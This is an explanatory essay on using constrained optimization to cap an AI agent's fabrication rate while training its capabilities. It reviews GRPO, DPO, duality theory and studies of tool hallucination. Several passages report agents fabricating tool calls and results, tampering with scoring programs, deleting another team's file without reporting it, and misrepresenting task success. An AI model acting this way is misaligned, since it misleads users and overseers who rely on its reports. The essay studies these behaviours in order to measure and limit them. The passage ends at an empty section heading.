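# Can constrained optimization hold an AI agent's fabrication rate fixed while its capabilities are trained?

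## What does it mean to hold a fabrication rate fixed during training?

A large language model generates text piece by piece, drawing each piece from probabilities it computes from the text so far. An agent is a language model that also acts in an environment by calling tools, for example to search a database or send a message, and reads the results before continuing. Agents sometimes fabricate, meaning that they present as real a tool, a tool result, a fact or a completed action for which they have no basis. The fabrication rate is the share of cases in which they do this. Developers would like to make agents more capable without raising this rate, but that has proved difficult. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) found that training for better reasoning came with more invented and misused tools.

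Constrained optimization maximizes one quantity while keeping another within a limit. Here, training must maximize the agent's utility, meaning how well it does its tasks, while keeping its fabrication rate at or below a budget the developer chooses. "Fixed" is a slightly loose word for this, since the rate may be below the budget.

### From a pretrained model to an agent

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection. All later training is called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into instruction fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers; preference fine-tuning, which moves the model's style and behaviour towards what people prefer; and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

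In reinforcement learning, a learner repeatedly observes a state, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and changes its policy to collect more reward in future. The policy gives each possible action its probability in each state, and here the language model is the policy. An episode is one complete attempt at a task. In the older training of chatbots, as Lambert explains, an episode was one prompt and one completion. An agent's episode can include many tool calls, with the agent reading each result before its next step, and the reward often arrives only at the end. Training starts from a pretrained model, with all its abilities and habits, rather than from random behavior.

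In an example from Yin and colleagues, a user asks an agent for the current time in Park Forest Village. The agent has no clock or web access, and its pretraining data cannot contain the answer. An honest response is abstention, in which the agent says it has no tool for looking up the time. A fabricated response reports a call to a function such as "get_current_time" and states a time, although neither the function nor its output exists. If the agent's one tool changes the time zone of the user's calendar, calling it is an unwarranted action, because it alters the calendar for no good reason even if the agent has said nothing false. If the agent had a working clock among its tools, the same refusal would be an over-refusal, because the agent could have answered the question.

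The same model can fabricate on one request and be honest on the next, so the thing to control is how often it fabricates. Three of the real responses that Yin and colleagues print come from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. When a user told it to look up a restaurant's address with a tool that did not exist, it falsely reported using the tool and fabricated an address in "Foodville, USA". When a user wanted a vehicle rerouted around roadworks, it took an unwarranted action by calling the only available tool, which updated sensor calibration. When a user asked it to run a DNA analysis script and it had only a tool for vehicle routes, it abstained, replying that none of its functions could do this.

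### Three ways to discourage fabrication

The simplest remedy is a penalty with a fixed weight. A detector (a rule, a classifier or a second language model acting as judge) flags each episode that contains a fabrication, and the training program subtracts a set amount from that episode's reward. The developer chooses this amount but not the fabrication rate that results. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, that abstention earns 0, and that an invented answer matches the reference 30% of the time. With a penalty of 0.4, fabricating earns 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 on average, which is less than abstaining earns. If further training improves the agent's guesses until half of them match, fabricating earns 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, which is more than abstaining earns. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that penalty weights in general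 need tuning and do not guarantee that the policy stays within a limit.

Language models are often trained on such rewards with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in their experiments) and scores each one. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, shows how much better or worse a response did than the rest of its group. Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Clipping limits the size of each update, and a further term keeps the model close to a reference copy. Suppose the agent responds to the Park Forest Village request four times, abstaining twice for a reward of 0 and fabricating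 twice for a reward of −1. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstentions get an advantage of +1 and the fabrications −1. If the agent fabricates all four times, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The group then produces no update apart from the pull towards the reference model, an effect that *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) also describes for groups where all or none of the samples solve a problem. A penalty for fabrication can therefore have no effect on requests where the agent always fabricates.

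Preference pairs dispense with numerical rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, takes a prompt with one preferred and one rejected response and minimizes

loss = −log σ( β × [Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)] ),

where Δ of a response is the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under a frozen reference model, σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that governs how far the model may move from the reference. Lowering the loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and the pairs that the model currently ranks most wrongly weigh most. The model need not generate anything new during this training. Yin and colleagues built two sorts of pairs. Where the necessary tool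 was missing, they preferred an honest admission to an invented call; where the tool was present, they preferred a correct call to a needless refusal. The second sort was there to stop the model from learning to refuse everything. Nowhere in the loss does a target rate appear, so a developer who wants 5% has to train, measure and adjust the data or β.

With a constraint, the training problem is to maximize the average task reward subject to a fabrication rate of at most 5%. The usual implementation still penalizes fabrication, but the weight of the penalty, called the multiplier, changes during training. If the measured rate is 9%, the multiplier rises; if the rate is 3%, it falls, though never below zero. The developer therefore sets the limit on the rate directly, instead of choosing a fixed penalty and finding out what rate results, but has to find out how much utility is lost by meeting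 that limit. The loss may be large.

### A rate of what?

A 5% limit on fabrication is ambiguous unless the denominator is specified. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests and has the means to fulfil 900 of them. It completes 760 of those and needlessly declines 140. Nobody could fulfil the other 100 with the tools provided, and the agent abstains on 60 of them and fabricates answers to 40. It has therefore attempted 800 answers in total.

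| Denominator | Calculation | Fabrication rate | Against a 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 40 / 1,000 | 4% | within it |
| Attempted answers | 40 / 800 | 5% | exactly at it |
| Requests that cannot be fulfilled | 40 / 100 | 40% | eight times over |

The agent's behaviour is the same in every row. The rates also respond differently when the mix of requests or the number of refusals changes. If the developer adds another 900 requests that the agent can fulfil, the rate per request drops to about 2.1%, though the agent is as likely as before to invent a time for Park Forest Village. If instead the agent declines 160 more of the requests it could have completed, the rate per attempted answer rises to 6.25%, though the agent fabricates no more than before. The rate per unfulfillable request stays the same in both cases, and it comes closest to what the user in the running case cares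 about. However, it ignores fabrications on requests the agent could have fulfilled, and someone has to know which requests those are to calculate it.

On a purpose-built test, that knowledge comes from the design. Yin and colleagues wrote requests for 296 tools and then withheld the tools, and two annotators removed any request that a model could partly answer from memory. Their rate is the number of flagged responses divided by all requests, none of which could be fulfilled, so it belongs in the bottom row of the table. Such a figure is not comparable to a rate from ordinary traffic, where most requests may be routine.

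The numerator needs an equally careful definition. The judge model in that study flags a response that claims or invents a tool, answers directly without any tool, or calls an irrelevant tool. It passes a response that explains how the user might call the tool if it existed. Its count therefore mixes fabrications with unwarranted actions. The rate also depends on whether the unit is a step or an episode. An agent that fabricates in 1% of its steps, independently at each step, will fabricate at least once in about 18% of twenty-step episodes.

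### Three meanings of "hard constraint"

A hard constraint, the strictest kind, allows no violations. Kushwaha and colleagues discuss limits that must hold at every time step, and note that engineers often enforce them from outside the learner, with a filter that blocks a forbidden action before it takes effect. For an agent, a program can reject any call to a tool that is not on a list of available tools, so calls to invented tools cannot run. No comparable filter exists for a sentence stating a made-up time, because the program would first have to recognize that the time has no basis. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) also observe, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, that policies under such strict rules usually earn less reward.

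Many papers call a constraint "hard" when it only limits an expected value. Kushwaha and colleagues, for example, write of treating costs as "hard constraints" even though the limit applies to an average. An agent under a 5% limit on its expected fabrication rate can fabricate in 50 of 1,000 episodes and still comply fully, even if all 50 involve the same kind of request. The constraint is hard only in the sense that training may not exceed the limit in exchange for more reward, as it could with a penalty.

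The remaining sense is a limit that holds with high probability, and it comes in two versions. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a rule under which the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a threshold must stay below a small ε. For instance, the rule could require that fewer than 1% of an agent's episodes contain more than two fabrications. If the threshold is zero, so that even one fabrication exceeds it, the rule is close to an expected-rate constraint. This is because, as Kushwaha and colleagues explain, when a failure costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the average cost is essentially the probability of failure.

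The other version concerns how sure the developer can be. Suppose a finished agent fabricates in 10 of 200 test episodes. The observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 2.5% and 9%. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%, the developer would need a lower observed rate or a much larger test.

### Throughout training or only at the end

A training run produces a long series of policies, and a limit on the fabrication rate can apply to each of them or only to the last. If the rate starts at 2%, climbs to 30% as the agent learns to use tools, and falls to 4.8% by the final step, the last policy meets a 5% limit even though many earlier ones exceeded it.

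Wachi and colleagues make this distinction by marking whether each algorithm they classify has a safety guarantee during training, after convergence (once learning has settled), or both. Of the eighteen algorithms they list for expected-cost limits where the agent learns by acting, one has a guarantee that covers training, five have a guarantee only after convergence, and twelve have neither. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) similarly reports that most work limits an expectation and meets the limit only asymptotically, with a possibly unbounded number of violations on the way. Kushwaha and colleagues add that guarantees during learning usually require extra assumptions, such as a safe policy to start from. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) belongs to the smaller body of work that requires constraints to hold with certainty, even during training.

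How much the difference matters depends on where the agent learns. A robot that falls during training may break, but an agent that invents a time in a sandbox, with simulated tools and no real user, harms nobody, so a limit on the final model may be enough. Keeping the rate within the limit throughout training matters when the agent trains on live systems, or when the developer wants to be able to stop at any step and release the current model. Most of the literature on constrained reinforcement learning uses the weaker requirement in both respects, limiting an expected rate and only for the final model.

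## Does capability training raise fabrication, and what do the usual remedies cost?

Limiting the fabrication rate is worthwhile only if capability training raises the rate and simpler ways of lowering it have serious drawbacks. Yin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on both points. They trained a small model to use tools, measured how often it fabricated before and after, and then tried two of the usual remedies.

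### How the tests work

Yin and colleagues started from 349 tools in Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of agent safety tests in areas such as web search, transport, finance and healthcare. For each of two tests, ChatGPT-4o wrote one request per tool. After the annotators reviewed the requests, 296 remained in each test.

In the no-tool test, the agent has no tools, and the request typically names the tool the user wants, such as "get_restaurant_address". In the distractor test, the request describes a task without naming a tool, and the agent has one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator when the user asks about the weather. The agent should abstain on every request in both tests.

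DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, judged all the responses and counted unwarranted actions together with fabrications. The unwarranted actions arise only in the distractor test, where the agent can call the irrelevant tool and its instructions explain at length how to make calls. In the no-tool test, every flagged response is a fabrication of some kind, although the user invites it by writing as if the tool existed. Yin and colleagues checked a subset of the judge's verdicts by hand and found that the vast majority agreed with human evaluation, but they do not report the agreement rate.

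### Training with and without a reasoning step

Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, following ReCall, a published method. The model writes out its reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result and continues until it has an answer. The reward depends only on the outcome. The training tasks came from SynTool, a synthetic collection that includes the required tools and correct answer for each task. Utility here means the average reward on held-out SynTool tasks.

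Training roughly doubled that reward, from 0.22 to 0.45. Over the same run, the no-tool rate rose from 34.8% to 90.2% and the distractor rate from 54.7% to 100%. The agent had become better at using tools in general, since its score on a separate test of multi-turn tool calling rose from 13.6 to 23.5. Its scores on two instruction-following tests fell by only 2.6 and 1.4 points, so it had not simply stopped following instructions.

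To test whether the reasoning was responsible, Yin and colleagues repeated the training with the same data, reward and settings but had the model call tools without reasoning first. The no-tool rate then reached only 41.4% and the distractor rate only 63.6%. They conclude that the rise is most closely associated with the reasoning step, not with reinforcement learning in general.

The gap between the two runs is far too large to be chance, but the model also learned less in the run without the reasoning step. Its reward rose by only 0.06, to 0.28, compared with a gain of 0.23 with reasoning. For each 0.01 of reward gained, the no-tool rate rose by about 1.1 points without reasoning and 2.4 points with it. By this crude measure, reasoning doubles the fabrication that accompanies a given gain in reward, while the raw increases differ eightfold. A fairer comparison would test the reasoning model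 at the point in training when its reward passed 0.28.

Yin and colleagues also trained the original model on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems that involve no tools. As its arithmetic improved, its fabrication rate rose again on both tests. A constraint based only on fabrication in the arithmetic problems would not have detected the increase.

For the last comparison, Yin and colleagues ran both tests on eight pairs of existing models, each with a version that reasons more and a version that reasons less. The version that reasons more had the higher rate on both tests in every pair, but the size of the gap varied widely. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 had a no-tool rate of 74.3%, against 34.8% for the ordinary version. These two versions differ in much besides reasoning, so Qwen3-8B, which lets users switch reasoning on and off, provides cleaner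 evidence. Switching it on raised the distractor rate from 36.2% to 56.8%, but raised the no-tool rate only from 4.1% to 5.4%, or from 12 responses to 16.

Fabrication rates differ more between models than between versions of the same model with and without reasoning. The ordinary version of Kimi-K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, fabricated in 1.0% of no-tool requests, and the reasoning version did so in 4.4%. Even the reasoning version fabricated far less than the small Qwen model did before any reasoning training. More reasoning raised the rate for a given model, but a more capable model can still fabricate less than a weaker one.

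To look for a mechanism, Yin and colleagues compared the small model's internal activations before and after training, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical and 0 means completely dissimilar. After the arithmetic training, the score stayed above 0.9 in every layer when the model read arithmetic problems, but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers when it read tool requests. They describe this as a collapse of the model's representations of tools. However, an appendix to the paper shows that in the model trained on SynTool, the score in the first few layers fell to about 0.86 to 0.88 for both tool tasks and arithmetic problems. That model fabricated in 90.2% of cases in one test and 100% in the other, so heavy fabrication does not require a disturbance confined to tool requests.

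In a second analysis, Yin and colleagues tested whether activations differ between fabricated and correct responses to the same request. In the later layers, a simple classifier could tell the two apart a little over 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This result shows where the activations differ but doesn't explain why, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no complete causal account.

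### What the remedies cost

Both remedies start from the model trained with reasoning. The first adds a sentence to the agent's instructions forbidding the use of any tool not explicitly provided. The second trains the model with DPO on the two kinds of preference pairs described earlier.

| Model | No-tool rate | Distractor rate | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
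| Trained without a reasoning step | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning, then DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |
| Trained with reasoning, plus the instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

The instruction had almost no effect. It changed the no-tool rate by 8 responses out of 296, which could be chance. DPO reversed about three-fifths of the rise in each rate, but it also erased about half of the reward gained in training.

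Reward and fabrication rise together down the table, so no model beats another on both. The five points give only lower bounds on the frontier, which is the best utility attainable at each fabrication rate given what the model knows and can do. Each trained model shows that its own combination of rate and reward is attainable, but a better one may exist. For example, the frontier at a no-tool rate of 55.8% is at least 0.34, and it could be much higher.

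A short calculation suggests that the DPO result is not hard to improve on. Suppose a developer keeps two of the finished models, the one trained without a reasoning step and the one trained with it, and sends each request to the second with a probability of 0.295. Averages mix in proportion, so this pair would have

no-tool rate = 0.705 × 41.4% + 0.295 × 90.2% = 55.8%

reward = 0.705 × 0.28 + 0.295 × 0.45 = 0.33.

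Preference training with DPO did only slightly better than choosing between two models at random. The random choice would give the same no-tool rate as DPO, a reward 0.01 lower, and a distractor rate of 74.3%, which is about three points worse.

The experiments by Yin and colleagues do not establish their abstract's claim that reducing hallucination "unavoidably" degrades utility. They report one DPO model, without varying β or the mix of pairs, and they did not try any method that puts a limit on the hallucination rate. They list new reward designs among the remedies they did not explore, and some researchers who have tried such designs report less of a trade-off.

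The whole loss may also not be necessary. The reward comes from tasks where the right tools are present, and the two fabrication rates come from requests where they are missing. An agent that could always tell these situations apart would keep the full reward of 0.45 and never fabricate. This is easy in the no-tool test, where a few lines of code could make the agent decline any request that names a tool not on its list. The distractor test is harder because the agent has to judge whether the tool it has could do the job, and a small model will sometimes get this wrong in either direction. DPO's result also suggests this difficulty, since the reward fell even though some of the pairs favoured correct calls. Some trade-off may well remain for a model of this size, and how much depends on how well the model can learn to recognize a missing tool, which these experiments did not measure.

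The table also shows why the choice of budget matters: the original model already fabricated in 34.8% of no-tool requests. A budget of 35% would only require that training not increase fabrication, while a budget of 5% would require training to remove about six-sevenths of it while doubling the reward. Yin and colleagues tested neither budget.

### Is the reasoning or the reward responsible?

Yin and colleagues regard reasoning as the main factor in fabrication. They suggest that rewarding confident chains of reasoning teaches a model to fill gaps with plausible material. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, instead emphasizes the reward. When training rewards only correct final answers, declining to answer never earns anything, so training selects against it.

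Suppose a model being trained with GRPO responds eight times to a hard arithmetic problem. One response is correct and earns 1, while four wrong answers and three that decline to answer all earn 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the correct response gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. Declining therefore gets the same negative advantage as a wrong guess. But guessing sometimes produces a correct response with a large positive advantage, and declining never does, so over many problems the model learns to guess more often. Every problem in SynTool and GSM8K has an answer, so the model never meets a case where declining would have been right.

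The general rule is an old one, which Ravikumar takes from work by Chow (1970) on recognition errors. If an answer has probability p of being correct, attempting it pays more than declining when

p > (reward for declining − reward for a wrong answer) / (reward for a correct answer − reward for a wrong answer).

If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, any chance of success justifies an attempt. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, an attempt is justified only when the chance of success is above one half. With a penalty of 2 points, that threshold rises to two-thirds.

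Ravikumar applies the same reasoning to the benchmarks companies use to compare models, most of which also give no credit for declining to answer. To illustrate this, Ravikumar rescored eight older models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. GPT-4o had the second-highest accuracy, with 38.2% correct and 60.8% wrong. When a wrong answer lost as many points as a correct one gained, it dropped to sixth place, just behind Claude 3 Haiku, which answered only 5.1% correctly but declined 75.3% of the questions. All eight models scored below zero, so a model that declined every question would have come first. Such benchmarks influence which models companies release, but they affect training directly only when developers also use them as training data, as happened with GSM8K.

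Reward alone does not easily explain the run without a reasoning step, in which the no-tool rate rose by only 6.6 points even though the tasks were the same and the same reward gave no credit for declining. An explanation based only on reasoning has trouble with results from Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), cited by Ravikumar. Their study tested a procedure that flags sensitive passages in a model's output and has the model rewrite them. Without the procedure, switching on reasoning in Qwen3-8B raised the leakage of sensitive information from 74% to 84%. With it, reasoning lowered leakage from 47% to 42%. These are single runs on a different problem, but the effect of reasoning in them depended on what the set-up required the model to do.

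The two explanations are compatible. The reward may determine which direction training moves the model, and the reasoning step may let it move further. An experiment that could help separate them would train with reasoning but include tasks that cannot be solved with the tools provided, and reward the model for saying so. If the rate still climbed towards 90%, reasoning would be the likelier cause. Yin and colleagues did not run this experiment. Ravikumar's case that reasoning training weakens abstention rests partly on Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), who found that it worsened abstention by 24% on average across 20 datasets. That average comes from only two pairs of models and does not separate the two causes either.

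Ravikumar also appeals to a proof by Bastounis and colleagues (2024) that any system that always answers, and answers every rewording of a question consistently, must err infinitely often on certain classes of problems. Ravikumar does not claim that current language models meet these conditions, so the proof lends little support to an account of how training affects them.

Ravikumar considers the objection that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have already improved abstention by training for honesty, even though the benchmarks stayed the same. Ravikumar accepts that this training has narrowed the gap, but not that it can close it, and says the conclusion would change if an agent achieved an error rate below 10%, without changes to scoring, on a broad test of requests that its situation makes impossible to fulfil. On the narrower tests by Yin and colleagues, both versions of Kimi-K2 are already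 below 10% when there is no tool, but their rates are 15.5% and 21.3% when a distractor is present.

### Guessing and cheating by current models

The models in these experiments are small or older. Published figures for the leading models of late 2026 cover two related behaviours: guessing at facts and cheating on tasks.

The figures on guessing come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. When it introduced its test of factual knowledge, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued, much as Ravikumar does, that grading without a penalty for wrong answers encourages models and their developers to attempt every question. The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions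 it failed to answer correctly, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The firm also publishes each model's accuracy and a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. From these figures, one can estimate what each model does with 100 questions.

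| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | about 69% |

In this group, the models that answer more questions correctly also guess more. Carbon's rate is almost three times Argon's, partly because each additional correct answer makes the denominator smaller. Out of 100 questions, Carbon gives about ten more correct answers than Argon and only two or three more wrong ones, an exchange a developer might well accept.

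However, accuracy does not determine how much a model guesses. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) found that Grok 4 and GPT-5 were both 39% accurate on the first version of the test, but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier Google model. The questions have changed since then, but hardly enough to explain the fall to 4% and 11% in Google's newer models. These models therefore guess far less than their predecessor, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more capable models must guess more. The figures don't show how Google achieved this or whether it weakened other abilities.

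Scoring has also begun to change in the way Ravikumar recommends. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucination in the latest edition of its general model ranking. Developers who care about the ranking now have some reason to let a model decline to answer, although they still choose the reward used in training.

The main public source on cheating is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its cheating rate is the share of all runs, successful or not, in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and overstepping a boundary. One agent, told to free up space in shared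 file storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it, which is an unwarranted action but not necessarily a fabrication.

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models tested. Gray Swan also lists rates of 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

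GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less than any other model Gray Swan tested, yet it gives a wrong answer to 59% of the factual questions it cannot answer correctly. A low rate of one kind of dishonest behaviour does not imply a low rate of another, so a developer who capped cheating would not automatically limit guessing. Neither set of figures isolates the effect of training, because both compare finished products that differ in size, data and every stage of post-training. Yin and colleagues, by contrast, tested the same model before and after training.

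Neither test shows how often agents fabricate in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) comes closer by analyzing 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote software. In around 2% of sessions, the agent seriously misrepresented its success. One agent, for example, said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one that it could not convert. The 2% is a share of all sessions, so the rate could be much higher among sessions where the agent had a failure to report.

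## What does the theory of constrained decision processes guarantee?

The experiments in *The Reasoning Trap* don't show whether training could have kept fabrication under a limit, or how much that would have reduced utility. Engineers and mathematicians studied such limits long before language models existed, for example to maximize the traffic through a wireless network while keeping its connectivity above a target. Their theorems give conditions under which a limit reduces utility no more than necessary. A language-model agent easily meets some of these conditions, but others fail or are very hard to check.

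### The constrained problem

A Markov decision process is a model of step-by-step decisions. In each state s, the agent takes an action a with probability π(a|s), where π is its policy, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on s and a. For a language-model agent, the state includes all the text so far and the condition of its tools, and an action is the next piece of text or a tool call. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) also has one or more costs that must stay within budgets. With one cost, the problem is

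maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R(π) is the average total reward per episode, J_C(π) is the average total cost and d is the budget. If an episode costs 1 when it contains a fabrication and 0 otherwise, J_C(π) is the fabrication rate per episode, and d = 0.05 sets a 5% limit.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) presents this kind of expected-rate constraint as a relaxation of a limit on every possible response. It adopts the relaxation because the stricter limit is hard to enforce on a neural network.

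A limit per attempted answer does not fit this form at first, because it is a ratio of two averages that both depend on the policy. Multiplying both sides by the denominator solves the problem:

E[fabricated] / E[attempted] ≤ d becomes E[fabricated] − d × E[attempted] ≤ 0,

where E[…] is the average number per episode. The new constraint has a budget of 0. With d = 0.05, an abstention costs 0, a fabricated answer costs 0.95 and any other attempted answer costs −0.05, so nineteen answers without a fabrication offset one with a fabrication. The agent in the earlier example, which fabricated 40 of its 800 attempted answers, has a total cost of 40 × 0.95 − 760 × 0.05 = 0 and is exactly at the limit.

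A limit per unfulfillable request is simpler, because the policy does not affect how many such requests arrive. If 10% of all requests are unfulfillable, allowing fabrication on 5% of those is the same as capping such fabrications at 0.5% of all requests.

### Occupancy measures

J_R and J_C are complicated functions of the policy, since changing an early action alters the probabilities of all later states. The standard solution is to describe a policy by how often it reaches each state and takes each action there. For episodes of limited length, the occupancy measure q_h(s, a) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step h and takes action a. The average reward is then

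J_R = Σ q_h(s, a) × r(s, a),

summed over all steps, states and actions, and J_C is the same sum with costs in place of rewards. Both are linear in q.

Only some values of q are possible. They cannot be negative, and at the first step they must match the distribution of tasks. At every later step, as *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) sets out, the probability of being in a state must equal the probability of arriving there from the step before:

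Σ_a q_h(s, a) = Σ_{s′,a′} p(s | s′, a′) × q_{h−1}(s′, a′).

These conditions are linear too. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) therefore reduces the whole problem to a linear program, which maximizes a linear quantity under linear equations and inequalities. A linear program has no inferior local optimum where a solver could get stuck. Dividing q_h(s, a) by its sum over all actions in state s gives the policy's probability of taking action a in that state.

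This linear program is too large to solve for a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different twenty-token responses. It still matters because it shows that if policies can achieve two occupancy measures, some policy can also achieve any mixture of them. The main duality theorem depends on this fact.

### Why the best policy may have to be random

Suppose users keep sending the same request for a fact the agent cannot look up. As in an earlier example, an invented answer matches the reference 30% of the time and then earns a reward of 1, while abstaining earns 0. Always inventing an answer gives a fabrication rate of 100% and an average reward of 0.3. Under a 5% budget, the best policy invents an answer with 5% probability, for an average reward of 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015. The only deterministic policy within the budget is to always abstain, which earns nothing.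 The example also shows that when fabrication earns reward, the best policy uses the whole budget.

An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy. Adding constraints can make some randomness necessary. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves that a problem with M constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. With a single limit on fabrication, the agent would need to choose at random between two actions in at most one state.

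The agent may not need to randomize when requests vary. *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2025) proves for a broad class of models that deterministic policies can achieve everything random ones can, provided that no single starting state or next state has a positive probability. The agent can invent answers to a fixed 5% of different requests instead of a random 5% of identical ones. Text is discrete, so the theorem does not strictly apply to a language model, but the loss from being deterministic should be small if each request is rare. Language models usually sample their output at random, so the need to randomize is not a practical obstacle.

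### The Lagrangian and weak duality

The Lagrangian combines the reward and the constraint in one quantity:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Here λ is the multiplier. For a fixed λ, maximizing L is ordinary reinforcement learning in which every cost c reduces the reward by λc. Let D(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy can reach, let π* be the best policy within the budget, and let P* be its utility. Then

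D(λ) ≥ L(π*, λ) = P* − λ × (J_C(π*) − d) ≥ P*.

The first inequality holds because D(λ) is a maximum. The last holds because π* is within the budget, which makes the term in brackets zero or negative. This result, called weak duality, needs no further assumptions. For any multiplier λ, no policy within the budget can have a utility higher than D(λ).

The dual problem is to find the multiplier that makes this upper limit as low as possible. With one constraint, the multiplier is a single number, and D is convex, so the search is easy if one can calculate D. The lowest value is D*, and D* − P* is the duality gap.

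In the example with the repeated request, an agent that invents answers with probability p has L = 0.3p − λ(p − 0.05). D(λ) is therefore the larger of 0.3 − 0.95λ, from always inventing, and 0.05λ, from always abstaining. Its lowest value is 0.015, at λ = 0.3. This equals P*, so the gap is zero.

A developer could in principle use weak duality to put an upper limit on the utility attainable within a budget. However, that limit is D(λ), the true maximum of L. A training run that falls short of this maximum gives a lower number, which may not be an upper limit on the attainable utility.

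### Slater's condition and the policy that always abstains

Theorems that guarantee a zero gap usually assume Slater's condition, which requires some policy to keep its cost below the budget by a margin ξ > 0. A limit on fabrications per request meets this condition for any positive budget d, because a policy that always abstains has a rate of zero, which leaves a margin of d. A budget of zero fails the condition because no rate is below zero.

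With a limit per attempted answer, always abstaining is not enough, because an agent that attempts nothing and fabricates nothing has E[fabricated] − d × E[attempted] = 0, which meets the limit with no margin. The developer needs a policy that attempts some answers and fabricates fewer than 5% of them. For an agent that answers only the easiest tenth of requests and fabricates on 1% of those, the same expression equals 0.001 − 0.05 × 0.1 = −0.004. Most useful agents can probably manage something like this, but the developer has to check. Always abstaining would also not be enough if the developer required a minimum number of completed tasks, since an agent that always abstains completes none.

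The size of the margin matters too. Suppose the gap is zero and some policy π̄ has margin ξ. Then P* = D(λ*) ≥ J_R(π̄) + λ*ξ, where λ* is the optimal multiplier, and so

λ* ≤ (P* − J_R(π̄)) / ξ.

If each episode's reward is between 0 and 1, the optimal multiplier is at most 20 for a margin of 0.05, but could be as high as 250 for a margin of 0.004. A large multiplier also magnifies any error in the measured cost.

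### When the duality gap is zero

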